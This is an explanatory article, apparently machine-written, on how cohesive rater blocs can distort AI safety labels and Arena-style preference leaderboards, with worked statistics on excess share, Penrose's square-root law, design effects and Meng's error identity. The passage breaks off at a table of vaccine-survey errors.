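# Whether cohesive voting blocs can distort aggregate preference or safety ratings of AI systems

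## What is a voting bloc in the rating of AI systems?

A voting bloc, in the rating of AI systems, is a group of raters who agree with one another much more than with other raters. A bloc distorts an aggregate rating when its members judge differently from everyone else and their share of the ratings differs from their share of the people the rating should represent. How much this matters depends on the margin. A shift of two percentage points doesn't change the label of an answer that 80% of raters call safe, but it can swap first and second place on a leaderboard where the top two models each win about half of their head-to-head comparisons. A bloc with exactly its proper share of the ratings can also decide a close contest, but without distorting the result.

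### Safety labels and preference votes

In safety labelling, a rater reads a conversation between a person and a chatbot and marks the chatbot's answer safe or unsafe. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), raters in the United States judged 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable answer. They answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if any answer was "yes", "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" if every answer was "no". Of the 36,400 verdicts, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

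Someone then has to combine the raters' verdicts. The mean gives the share of raters who objected. A majority rule turns that share into one label. An "any violation counts" rule labels the answer unsafe if any rater objects. If two out of five raters object, the mean is 40%, the majority label is safe, and the any-violation label is unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues applied the any-violation rule to each rater's own answers and used a majority rule when they compared the crowd with experts.

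The rule determines how many like-minded raters it takes to settle a label. Aroyo and colleagues kept ratings from 104 raters per conversation, but they note that most annotation tasks use only three to five, and three like-minded raters are a majority on a panel of five.

In preference voting, a person sees two answers and picks the better one. The best-known venue is Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) described it as an open platform for evaluating language models through crowdsourced votes. A visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. In the version Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor could then choose either answer, call it a tie, or reject both with a "both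 are bad" button. The site showed the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone can vote as often as they like, but only votes on unnamed models count towards the ranking.

A safety label is an absolute judgment, in which the rater compares one answer with a standard they have in mind, whereas a choice between two answers is comparative. The two kinds of rating can behave differently, as Chen and colleagues found in 1,260,967 Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period, and on the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. Raters can therefore become stricter together without changing their order of preference, and a bloc with an unusually strict standard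 would probably shift safety labels more than rankings.

### How votes become scores

One could rank models by counting how often each one wins, but a model that happened to meet weak opponents would then look strong. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assigns every competitor a strength, and the chance of winning is that competitor's share of the two strengths:

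P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If A is three times as strong as B, A wins three votes in four. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, so two models that were never paired can still be compared through shared opponents.

For publication, Arena converts strengths to the scale of Elo ratings, the system for ranking chess players. The score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus 1,000. Arena describes this step as a "purely cosmetic transformation", since it leaves the predictions as they were. In terms of scores, the formula becomes:

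P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, while a small gap means only a slight preference. Suppose 1,000 people compare models A and B, nobody declares a tie, and 510 prefer A. The odds are 510 to 490, which gives A a lead of 400 × log₁₀(510/490), or about 7 points. If ten of the people who preferred A switched to B, the models would be tied.

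Seven points was also the distance between first and second place on Arena's overall ranking for 23–29 November 2026. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology outlet, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527 and Gemini 4 Argon at 1520, with margins of error of 10 and 5 points. The tenth model stood at 1501, which implies that the leader would win about 54 votes in 100 against it. The field was similarly tight in May 2026, when Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, counted only 50 points between first and fiftieth place. (They translate 50 points into a win probability of 0.53, but on the base-10 scale they use it is 0.57.)

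The formula has a term for each model but none for the voter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the method assumes the comparisons are sampled without bias. Arena's published method weights votes to correct for how often the platform draws each pair of models, but not for who is voting. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) say in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that the main conceptual flaw of the approach is that it treats all comparisons as if they came from one "average" person.

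Their illustration uses six models, a to f, and two imaginary electorates. In the divided electorate, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the mixed electorate, ten groups of equal size hold ten different orders. Both electorates produce the same result for every pair of models, so the Bradley–Terry ranking runs from a to f in both, and the scores can't be used to tell which electorate contains a large bloc. But if each user tries only the top three models, everyone in the mixed electorate finds a favourite among them, while 40% of users in the divided electorate find the three models they like least.

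### Why raters agree

A voting bloc in the rating of AI systems is a group of raters who agree with each other, whether or not they coordinate. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), a framework for analysing disagreement among raters, measures how much the members of a group agree with each other and with outsiders. One of its measures takes each group's most popular answer to every item and compares the groups "as if they were voting blocks". This comparison does not depend on the raters' intent. A hundred identical votes move an average by the same amount whatever the raters' reasons, although those reasons matter to an evaluator deciding whether to keep the votes.

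One reason raters vote alike is that they share an outlook. People want different things from a chatbot, and Haghtalab and colleagues give the examples of safety versus creativity, conciseness versus thoroughness, and formality versus warmth. Upbringing and social position also shape what a person finds harmful. Aroyo and colleagues record age, gender and ethnicity as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. A bloc need not match any of these categories, since people of any age, gender or ethnicity can prefer short answers.

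Raters may also agree because they share circumstances, most clearly a language. If a model writes poor Arabic, people who prompt it in Arabic will vote against it whatever their outlook. Moondra and colleagues analysed about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages. They describe the apparent noise in the global ranking as a mixture of "coherent but conflicting subpopulations", which become visible when the votes are grouped by language. Their data did not identify voters, so they could look for blocs only through attributes of the vote such as language, task and time.

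Recruitment can have a similar effect. Raters who come through one contractor share instructions, training and incentives, and if many of them paste the questions into the same chatbot, the evaluator receives one opinion many times. Voters who arrive around the same time can also judge alike. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same unchanged pair of models, the share of "both are bad" among voters' first recorded votes was 1.25 percentage points higher for each month later that they arrived. People who had grown used to better models applied a stricter standard.

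An organised bloc differs in that its members coordinate to reach a chosen result. It may consist of people who answer a call for votes, one person with many accounts, or a script. Its members can vote against their own judgement and concentrate on the contests where votes count most. The boundary is not always sharp, because enthusiasts for a company's models may sincerely prefer them and also respond to a request for votes.

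### Rater pool, target population and distortion

The *rater pool* is the group of people whose ratings an evaluator collects. The *target population* is the group whose judgement the aggregate should represent, such as a product's users, a country's adults or trained safety reviewers. *Distortion* is the gap between the rater pool's aggregate and the aggregate that the target population would give under the same rule.

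Suppose a group makes up 20% of the target population, and 80% of its members would mark a certain answer unsafe, compared with 40% of everyone else. Two evaluators each recruit 100 raters, who are typical of the groups they belong to.

| | Group's share | Raters who mark the answer unsafe | Majority label | Distortion of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 20% | 48% | safe | n/a |
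| Pool 1 | 20 of 100 | 48% | safe | none |
| Pool 2 | 50 of 100 | 60% | unsafe | 12 points |

The group has the same opinions in both pools. Whether it is over-represented depends on the population the rating is meant to represent. If pool 1 matches that population, pool 2 gives the group two and a half times its proper weight, which is enough to reverse the label. But if half the population belongs to the group, pool 2 is accurate and the rating from pool 1 is 12 points too low.

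The makeup of an actual rater pool differs from what was planned. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in twelve groups (three age bands by four ethnic categories), so each age band would have supplied a third of the raters. After they recruited 123 people and removed 19 for low-quality work, 49 of the remaining 104 (47%) were Gen Z. Equal thirds would not have matched the age structure of the United States either, because the researchers wanted enough raters in each group to compare the groups.

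Their companion dataset of 990 conversations drew on 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States. This pool is close to balanced if a rating is meant to weight the two countries equally, but more than half of it falls outside the target population if the rating is meant to represent only American users.

The definition also means that not every disagreement is distortion. The crowd's majority rating differed from the expert label in 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. These differences are distortion only if the evaluator was using the crowd as a substitute for experts, not if the aim was to measure the public's views.

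Organised blocs fit the same definition, with two complications. Automated accounts have no counterpart in the target population, so any number of them is too many. People who vote against their own judgement make the pool's result differ from the population's, even when they are present in the right proportion. Where one person may vote repeatedly, as on Arena, what matters is a bloc's share of votes, which may be far from its share of people.

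### Who relies on the ratings

It is unclear which population Arena aims to represent. In June 2026, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that "voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people", without specifying which people. He reported more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million visitors a month, but the platform's users chose to visit a site for comparing AI models and were not drawn at random from a wider population.

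Many organisations nevertheless use the results. In June, The Next Web (2026) called the leaderboard the "de facto scorecard for frontier AI models". LMArena (2026), which earns its revenue by selling evaluations, said in January that OpenAI, Google and xAI use them to improve their models. The ranking also circulates outside the laboratories. In April, the bank MUFG reprinted Arena's top 40 in its report *AI Weekly 4 10 Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026). By October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which cites TechCrunch. Arena had by then added a preliminary alignment ranking, which covers behaviour such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have completed a task.

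According to Chen and colleagues, providers use human ratings to look for signs that a new release has become worse, buyers use them to choose between models, and developers use them to train models. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe how developers also use safety labels for training, to build classifiers that detect unsafe text or to fine-tune the chatbot itself.

Preference votes are used to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Its scores then guide the chatbot's training. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) examines the use of the Bradley–Terry formula in reward models and describes it as less straightforward than using the formula to rank whole systems on a leaderboard. If one bloc supplies too many of the preferences used to train a reward model, the bloc's tastes can affect the answers that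 every user of the chatbot receives.

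## How far can a bloc of a given size move the result?

How far a bloc moves a result depends on the rule that combines the ratings. A mean shifts in proportion to the bloc's excess share. A majority label flips only when the bloc pushes the vote past 50%. On a leaderboard, if two models are otherwise equal, each percentage point of votes that always go to one of them opens a rating gap of about 3.5 points.

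### Shifting a mean

The mean of a rater pool is an average of the bloc's mean and everyone else's, weighted by their shares of the pool:

pool's mean = others' mean + bloc's share of pool × (bloc's mean − others' mean)

The target population's mean has the same form, with the bloc's share of the population in place of its share of the pool. Subtracting the second from the first gives the distortion:

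distortion = (share of pool − share of population) × (bloc's mean − others' mean)

The first bracket is the bloc's *excess share*. The derivation assumes that bloc members in the pool are typical of bloc members in the population, and likewise for non-members.

Suppose a bloc makes up 5% of the target population but 15% of the rater pool, and 90% of its members mark a certain answer unsafe, compared with 30% of everyone else. In the population, 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 30% = 33% would call the answer unsafe. In the pool, 0.15 × 90% + 0.85 × 30% = 39% do. The distortion is 6 percentage points, which is the bloc's excess share of the pool (10 points) multiplied by the gap between the two groups' unsafe rates (60 points), or 0.10 × 0.60.

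If the evaluator excluded every member of this bloc, the result would be 30%, which is off by 3 points in the other direction because 5% of the population sincerely holds the bloc's view. This error is half as large as the one from tripling the bloc.

The distortion cannot exceed the excess share, since two means on a scale from 0 to 1 are at most 1 apart. A bloc with an excess share of 10 points can move the mean by 10 points only if all its members say "unsafe" and nobody else does. The formula doesn't include the number of raters, so a pool of 100,000 people with these proportions is off by 6 points, just like a pool of 100, although its margin of error is much smaller.

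The formula applies to one answer at a time, and the distortions can cancel across answers. Suppose the other raters mark each of two answers unsafe half the time, while the bloc marks one unsafe 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. With an excess share of 10 points, the first answer's rating is 4 points too high and the second's is 4 points too low, so the chatbot's average over the two answers is correct. But a classifier trained on the separate ratings would still learn partly from the bloc's taste.

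### Flipping a label

Under a majority rule, a shift changes the label only if it moves the vote across 50%. In the example above, 39% is still a minority even with the bloc's triple weight, so the label stays "safe".

A much smaller bloc can flip a closer vote. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters belong to a bloc. Of the other 950, 456 (48%) mark an answer unsafe, so without the bloc the label would be "safe". Of the bloc's 50 members, 45 (90%) mark it unsafe. That brings the total to 501 of 1,000, or 50.1%, so the bloc changes the label to "unsafe" by moving the mean only 2.1 percentage points.

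The share of the pool at which the vote reaches 50% is

(50% − others' rate) / (bloc's rate − others' rate)

The table gives this share for blocs that differ in unity. Anything above it flips the label.

| Others who say "unsafe" | Bloc at 100% | Bloc at 90% | Bloc at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 45% | 9.1% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

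A loosely united bloc needs several times as many members as a tightly united one to change the result. The closeness of the vote matters at least as much. If 90% of a bloc favors an option, the bloc needs to make up a twentieth of the pool to change the result when 48% of the other voters favor that option, and a third of the pool when only 30% do.

If the bloc also makes up 5% of the target population, the new label is correct. If it makes up only 2%, the population's figure is 48.8%, so the label is wrong.

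When an evaluator draws a panel of five at random, the panel's majority can differ from the pool's. If 48% of the pool would say "unsafe", the majority label is "unsafe" about 46% of the time. If a bloc raises the pool's figure just past half, to 50.1%, that chance rises to about 50%. The bloc therefore slightly changes the probability of an "unsafe" label on many items.

When one objection is enough to label an answer unsafe (the any-violation rule), strict blocs have more influence than lenient ones. Suppose ordinary raters object to a harmless answer 2% of the time. A random panel of five will then label it unsafe about 9.6% of the time. If 5% of the pool belongs to a bloc that objects 90% of the time, this rises to 28%. If the same share belongs to a bloc that never objects, the rate falls only from 9.6% to 9.1%, because lenient raters can't cancel another panel member's objection.

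### Penrose's square-root result

The label flipped only because the other raters were nearly, but not exactly, evenly split. Another question is how often a bloc would win if the other raters had no common leaning. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, studied the mathematics of such votes in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946). His papers from about that time include *Graph and Tabulated Data*, which he prepared for an essay on how resolute minorities control groups. It contains a table headed "Percentages of Decisions Controlled by Resolute Blocs".

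Suppose 10,000 people vote independently between two options, each equally likely to choose either, and a bloc adds 100 votes for one of them. If a vote for the bloc's option counts as +1 and a vote against it as −1, the total of the independent votes averages zero, with a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. The bloc loses only if that total is below −100, which happens about 16% of the time because the total roughly follows a bell curve. The bloc therefore wins about 84% of the time.

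| United votes against 10,000 others | Share of all votes | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 69% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 84% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 98% |

The bloc does so well because the other voters mostly cancel one another out. It only has to outvote the margin that remains, which grows with the square root of their number. To have an 84% chance of winning, a bloc needs 10 votes against 100 others, or 9% of the total, but only 1,000 against a million, or 0.1%. On these assumptions, a bloc needs a smaller share of the votes in a larger electorate to have the same chance of winning.

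A voter can win often without having influence, since someone whose vote never matters is still on the winning side half the time. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, explain how Penrose corrected for this luck. If r is the chance that a voter is on the winning side, the voter's power is 2r − 1. It is 0 for a voter whose vote never matters and 1 for a dictator. It also equals the chance that the voter is decisive, meaning the result would change if the voter switched sides. For the bloc of 100, power is 2 × 0.84 − 1 = 0.68, so the bloc decides 68% of votes. In the other 32%, the margin among the remaining voters is too large for the bloc to overturn, and the result goes the bloc's way half the time.

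A lone voter among the 10,000 is decisive about 0.8% of the time. The chances of a hundred lone voters add up to 80%, but the bloc is decisive 68% of the time, because power is not additive. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of the European Community's Council of Ministers in 1958, where France and Germany each had a power of 0.3125 and Belgium had 0.1875. These add up to 0.8125, but if the three countries had agreed always to vote together, their bloc would have had a power of 0.75.

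A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In the same council, Luxembourg held one of the 17 votes, about 6%, but its voting power was zero. Passing a measure took 12 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could be decisive only if the other members cast exactly 11 in favor. They never could, because each of the other five had an even number of votes.

### When the other raters lean one way

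Penrose's figures depend on the other voters having no common leaning. If each of the 10,000 instead has a 52% chance of opposing the bloc, the expected surplus against it is 5,200 − 4,800 = 400 votes, and the standard deviation is still about 100. A bloc of 100 then wins only if the surplus falls three standard deviations below its expected value, which happens about one time in 750. A bloc of 200 wins about 2% of the time. To win 84% of the time, the bloc needs 500 votes: 400 to cancel the expected surplus and 100, or one standard deviation, to allow for random variation.

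The chance part grows with the square root of the number of voters, while the lean grows in proportion to that number. The next table shows how many united votes a bloc needs for an 84% chance of winning, with the bloc's share of all votes in brackets.

| Other voters | Others evenly split | Others lean 52–48 against the bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (9.1%) | 14 (12.3%) |
| 10,000 | 100 (1.0%) | 500 (4.8%) |
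| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 41,000 (3.9%) |

With an even split, the share of voters a bloc needs falls towards zero as the electorate grows, but with a lean of 52–48 it levels off at just under 4%, the threshold for a fully united bloc in the table of majority labels above. The square-root result therefore applies only when the lean is small compared with chance variation. Among 10,000 voters, a split of 51–49 produces a surplus of 200 votes, twice the standard deviation.

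### Do real voters behave like independent coin tosses?

John Banzhaf independently arrived at ideas similar to Penrose's in the 1960s, and others used them to argue about the design of the US Electoral College and the European Union's Council of Ministers. If everyone votes by coin toss, the probability that a vote is decisive in a place with n voters is proportional to 1/√n. Each voter in a place with four times as many voters then has half the chance of being decisive. In *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, Kirsch (2006) states the traditional conclusion that a country's voting power should be proportional to the square root of its population if citizens are to have equal influence. He also points out that this law assumes people within each country vote independently, and he studies cases where they don't.

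Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption that people vote like coin tosses against election results. If they did, the winning margin, as a percentage, would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, and large elections would nearly always be close. They modelled the margin as proportional to a power of the number of voters. The exponent would be −0.5 for coin tosses and 0 if margins were unrelated to size. For presidential votes by state from 1960 to 2000, the best fit was −0.16. They found a similarly weak relationship in US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections, and summarised the overall pattern as an exponent of roughly −0.1.

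Their explanation is that voters move together. A recession or scandal shifts opinion across a region or a whole country, and adding more voters does not average the shift away. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. If it had behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would have varied about a sixth as much as Vermont's, but the uncertainty was not appreciably smaller.

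Gelman and colleagues then removed the shared movements from the data. For each election, they shifted the results of all 435 congressional districts so that the national vote was tied, and shuffled the districts at random into imaginary states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the coin-toss value. This is strong evidence that Penrose's arithmetic is sound for independent groups of voters and that dependence between voters causes the failure. In *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) considered voters arranged in a tree, where voters closer together have more strongly correlated votes. In such models, variation in the vote share falls as the electorate grows, but more slowly than the square-root rule predicts.

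A small bloc has much less influence when voters' opinions shift together. As a simple extension of the coin-toss model, Gelman and colleagues mention letting the probability of voting for one side vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Among 10,000 voters, the surplus then has a standard deviation of about 1,000 instead of 100. A bloc of 100 wins only 54% of the time. To win 84% of the time, a bloc needs about 1,000 votes, or about 100,000 among a million voters. The required share stays at about 10% as the electorate grows, whereas it shrinks in the original coin-toss model, even though the contest is even on average in both.

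Defenders of Penrose's measure reply that it is not meant to predict elections. Felsenthal and Machover were answering earlier critics, but their argument also bears on this evidence. They distinguish *a priori* power, which comes from the voting rule alone, from actual power, which also depends on interests, alliances and persuasion. The designers of a constitution don't know what future votes will be about. In their view, giving members equal a priori power is like giving citizens equality before the law, which nobody expects to make them equally successful. The measure also provides a baseline for estimating how much alliances and preferences add to a priori power.

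Another objection was philosophical. The coin-toss model treats every possible division of the voters as equally likely, on the principle that ignorance gives no reason to favour one over another. Max Albert argued that critics had discredited this principle long ago. Felsenthal and Machover answered that the known contradictions arise when there are infinitely many possibilities, whereas n voters can divide in only 2ⁿ ways.

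Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should not depend on passing political patterns. But they argue that a general rule should fit voters on average, and that treating all voters alike doesn't require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can give every voter the same role and still allow neighbours' votes to be correlated. Their evidence supports weights roughly proportional to population, not to its square root.

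The critics have the stronger case when the task is to judge an existing set of ratings. Felsenthal and Machover concede that a priori power does not measure the current power of known voters on known issues. An evaluator who has the ratings can see which way the other raters lean. Most raters would lean heavily against an answer that explained how to poison a neighbour, for example, and a bloc of a hundred among ten thousand would not change the result. Penrose's 84% applies to a case unusually favourable to a bloc, in which nothing else pushes the other raters to one side.

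Correlated votes also make influence harder to define. Grimmett's *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems* distinguishes absolute influence, the chance that switching a vote would change the result, from conditional influence, how strongly the result goes along with the vote. The two agree when votes are independent but can differ when votes are correlated. Raters who respond to the same features of an answer as everyone else will often be on the winning side, even when switching their votes would have changed nothing. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a bloc caused the results just because it was often on the winning side.

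### Shifting a leaderboard score

In the Bradley–Terry model, a bloc changes the odds from which the scores are calculated. Suppose a share f of the votes between models A and B always goes to A, the other votes split evenly, and nobody declares a tie. A then wins f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2 of the votes, and B wins (1 − f)/2. On the Elo scale, the gap between them is

400 × log₁₀((1 + f) / (1 − f))

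| Votes that always go to A | A's share of all votes | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 3.5 |
| 2% | 51% | 7 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 20% | 60% | 70 |

These effects are large for a crowded ranking. A united bloc of 2% would open a gap between two otherwise equal models as wide as the gap between first and second place in the Arena rankings described earlier. A bloc of 7.5% would match the gap between first and tenth place, and a bloc of 14% would match the gap between first and fiftieth.

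Only part of such a gap is distortion. If 5% of the target population would always choose A, A would lead by 17 points in a vote of the whole population. If those people cast 15% of the votes, A would lead by 52 points, of which 35 are distortion. Repeat voting can also inflate a bloc's share. A bloc of 1% whose members each vote five times as often as everyone else casts 4.8% of the votes and moves the result by almost 17 points.

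A partly united bloc has the same effect as a smaller, fully united one. If its members choose A with probability u and everyone else is evenly split, its effective share is its actual share multiplied by (2u − 1). A bloc with 10% of the votes that picks A three times out of four has the same effect as a fully united bloc with 5%.

The formula also assumes that the bloc supplies the same share of votes in all of A's contests. If eleven equally good models met equally often and the bloc supplied 5% of the votes in contests between A and B but none elsewhere, A would lead B by about 3 points instead of 17, because comparisons with the other nine models would keep both scores near their old values. The bloc's effect therefore depends heavily on whether it can choose its contests, which is why researchers who simulate vote rigging consider how voters recognise a model.

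A bloc of a given size moves the score more when it backs an underdog. If other voters choose A only 25% of the time, A starts 191 Elo points behind. If a bloc casting 5% of all votes always chooses A, A's share rises to 28.75% and the gap shrinks by 33 points, almost twice the shift between equal models. The shift is larger because Elo gaps grow faster as vote shares move away from 50%. A is still 158 points behind, however, so the ranking does not change. A bloc can change the ranking more easily when the models are closely matched.

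### Which conditions matter

Under all these rules, a bloc's size is a poor guide to its effect. A bloc that makes up 30% of the pool and 10% of the population causes no distortion on an answer its members judge like everyone else. But a fully united bloc that makes up 4% of the pool and has no counterpart in the population can flip a label if 48% of the other raters already agree with it.

The bloc's excess share and its distance from the other raters determine the size of the shift. A more united bloc can be further from the other raters. The shift changes a label or ranking only if the contest is close enough. An evaluator can tell how close the contest is from the votes, and can estimate the bloc's unity and distance once it is clear who belongs to it. Excess share is harder to establish because it also depends on the target population, which includes people who never rated anything.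 An evaluator who has not chosen a target population cannot calculate it.

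## How does a bloc's effect differ from sampling error?

Sampling error is the chance difference between a random sample and the population it came from. It shrinks as the sample grows. An over-represented bloc, however, distorts the result by the same amount no matter how many ratings an evaluator collects. The margin of error published with most surveys and leaderboards measures only sampling error, so a large rater pool can produce a wrong result with a small margin of error.

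### What a margin of error covers

Suppose an evaluator picks 100 people at random from a recruitment channel and asks whether an answer is unsafe. Another 100 people from the same channel would give a slightly different result. If a share p of the people in the channel would say "unsafe", the results of repeated samples of n people have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which statisticians call the standard error. About 95% of the results lie within 1.96 standard errors of p, which gives the usual formula:

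margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% confidence interval is the result plus or minus the margin of error. About 95% of such intervals contain the true share for the channel, but they contain the true share for the target population that often only if the channel resembles that population.

In the earlier example, a bloc made up 5% of the target population and 15% of the rater pool, so 39% of the pool called an answer unsafe, compared with 33% of the population. The next table shows what happens if the evaluator keeps recruiting through the same channel.

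| Raters | Margin of error | Typical interval | Chance that the interval contains 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 points | 29.4–48.6% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 36.0–42.0% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 38.0–40.0% | practically zero |

The estimate from the pool of 100 is no closer to the true value on average, but its interval is wide enough to include that value most of the time, while the interval from the pool of 10,000 is too narrow to include it.

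Bias and sampling error can be combined into one measure. The average squared error is the square of the bias (here 6 points) plus the square of the standard error (0.5 points for 10,000 raters), so the typical error is still about 6 points. A simple random sample of only 61 people from the target population would have the same typical error. The pool's effective sample size is therefore 61, and another million raters from the same channel would not noticeably increase it.

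### Why a random sample can safely contain a bloc

A survey can be reliable even when the population is divided. In a simple random sample, everyone in the target population has the same chance of selection, so a cohesive group appears in roughly its true proportion. If the bloc is 5% of the population, a sample of 1,000 contains about 50 of its members, and 95% of such samples contain between about 36 and 64. This holds even if the members have all agreed to give the same answer.

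The ordinary margin of error already allows for chance variation in the number of bloc members sampled. For a given sample size, it depends only on the overall share, so it is the same whether or not the people who object form a bloc. With 1,000 raters and a share of 33%, it is 2.9 points. The variance of a single verdict is 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.221, of which 0.204 comes from disagreement among bloc members and among the other raters, and only 0.017 from the difference between the two groups. If the evaluator fixed the number of bloc members at exactly 50, the margin would therefore fall only from 2.9 points to 2.8.

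This is compatible with Gelman and colleagues' finding that voters' opinions shift together. A recession that shifts opinion across a whole electorate makes an election harder to predict a year ahead. But a random sample taken after the shift measures the new opinion as accurately as it would have measured the old one.

A bloc makes aggregate ratings less accurate when some people are more likely than others to enter the sample, or when people enter it in groups. Unequal selection causes *bias*, an error in the same direction every time. Recruitment in groups can leave the result correct on average, but makes it vary more from one sample to the next.

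### Recruiting raters in clusters

Suppose an evaluator picks 20 online communities at random from a long list and recruits 50 raters from each. Members of a community tend to think alike, so the fiftieth member adds less information than a stranger would. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if members agree no more than strangers do, and 1 if everyone in a community gives the same answer. If m is the number of raters from each community, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by the *design effect*:

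design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the 1 is the variance a rater would contribute alone, and each of the m − 1 other raters from the same community adds ρ. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 1,000 raters give the same precision as 1,000 / 5.9, or about 170, independent ones. If opinion is evenly split, the true margin of error is 7.5 points, while the ordinary formula gives 3.1.

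When opinion is evenly split overall, even a correlation of 0.1 means the share who say "unsafe" varies between communities with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

| Recruitment | Raters | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 200 communities of 5 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 714 |
| 20 communities of 50 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 169 |
| 20 communities of 500 | 10,000 | 50.9 | 196 |

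Recruiting ten times as many raters from the same 20 communities adds almost no precision. If the correlation between ratings within a community is 0.1, the effective sample size can never exceed 20 / 0.1 = 200. Adding communities does help, because the error comes from which communities the evaluator happened to pick. If the evaluator chose the communities that were easiest to reach, the sample may also be biased, and adding more communities of the same sort won't fix that.

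Automated raters can be highly correlated too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested a panel of nine language models from seven model families on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would. In the design-effect formula, an average correlation of about 0.44 would cause the same loss. Raters who all paste their questions into the same chatbot would probably be even more correlated.

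### Meng's error identity

The design effect describes extra variance, so it can't measure the bias from unequal selection. Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, published a formula in 2018 that covers both. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, a paper Meng co-wrote, express the error of a sample average as a product of three terms:

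sample mean − population mean = data defect correlation × √((N − n) / n) × σ

The *data defect correlation* is the correlation, across the population, between people's answers and whether those answers are in the data (1 if they are, 0 if they aren't). It is positive if people who would say "unsafe" are more likely to be in the data. The square root measures *data scarcity*, where N is the population size and n the sample size, and it falls to zero when everyone has answered. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, which Bradley and colleagues call the problem's inherent difficulty. If everyone would give the same answer, σ is zero and any sample is accurate.

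If the target population for the earlier pool of 10,000 is a million people, data scarcity is √99, or 9.95, and σ is √0.221, or 0.47. Since the error is 0.06, the data defect correlation must be 0.06 / (9.95 × 0.47), or about 0.013. In a simple random sample from a million people, its typical size is only 0.001. The bloc has therefore made the error about 13 times as large as chance would, even though most researchers would dismiss a correlation as weak as 0.013.

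In a country of 250 million adults, scarcity for the same pool is about 158, and a correlation of 0.0008 produces the 6-point error. Very slight differences in who takes part can therefore bias a sample from a large population. Doubling the pool through the same channel leaves the error at 6 points. Scarcity falls to about 112, but the correlation rises to about 0.0011 because the additional raters are as unrepresentative as the first ones.

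The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any sample, however it was collected. The excess-share formula attributes an error to one bloc, while the data defect correlation covers every way people's answers are related to whether they appear in the data. However, calculating the correlation requires knowing the population's true average.

### A quarter of a million responses worth fewer than ten

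Survey estimates can rarely be checked against the true figure, but those for Covid-19 vaccination could be, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses. Bradley and colleagues compared the CDC's figures for adults with three online surveys from the first half of 2021.

| Survey | Average number of responses | Error by mid-May 2021 | Design effect from weighting |
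|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | 1.4–1.5 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points | 4.4–4.8 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points | 1.1–1.2 |

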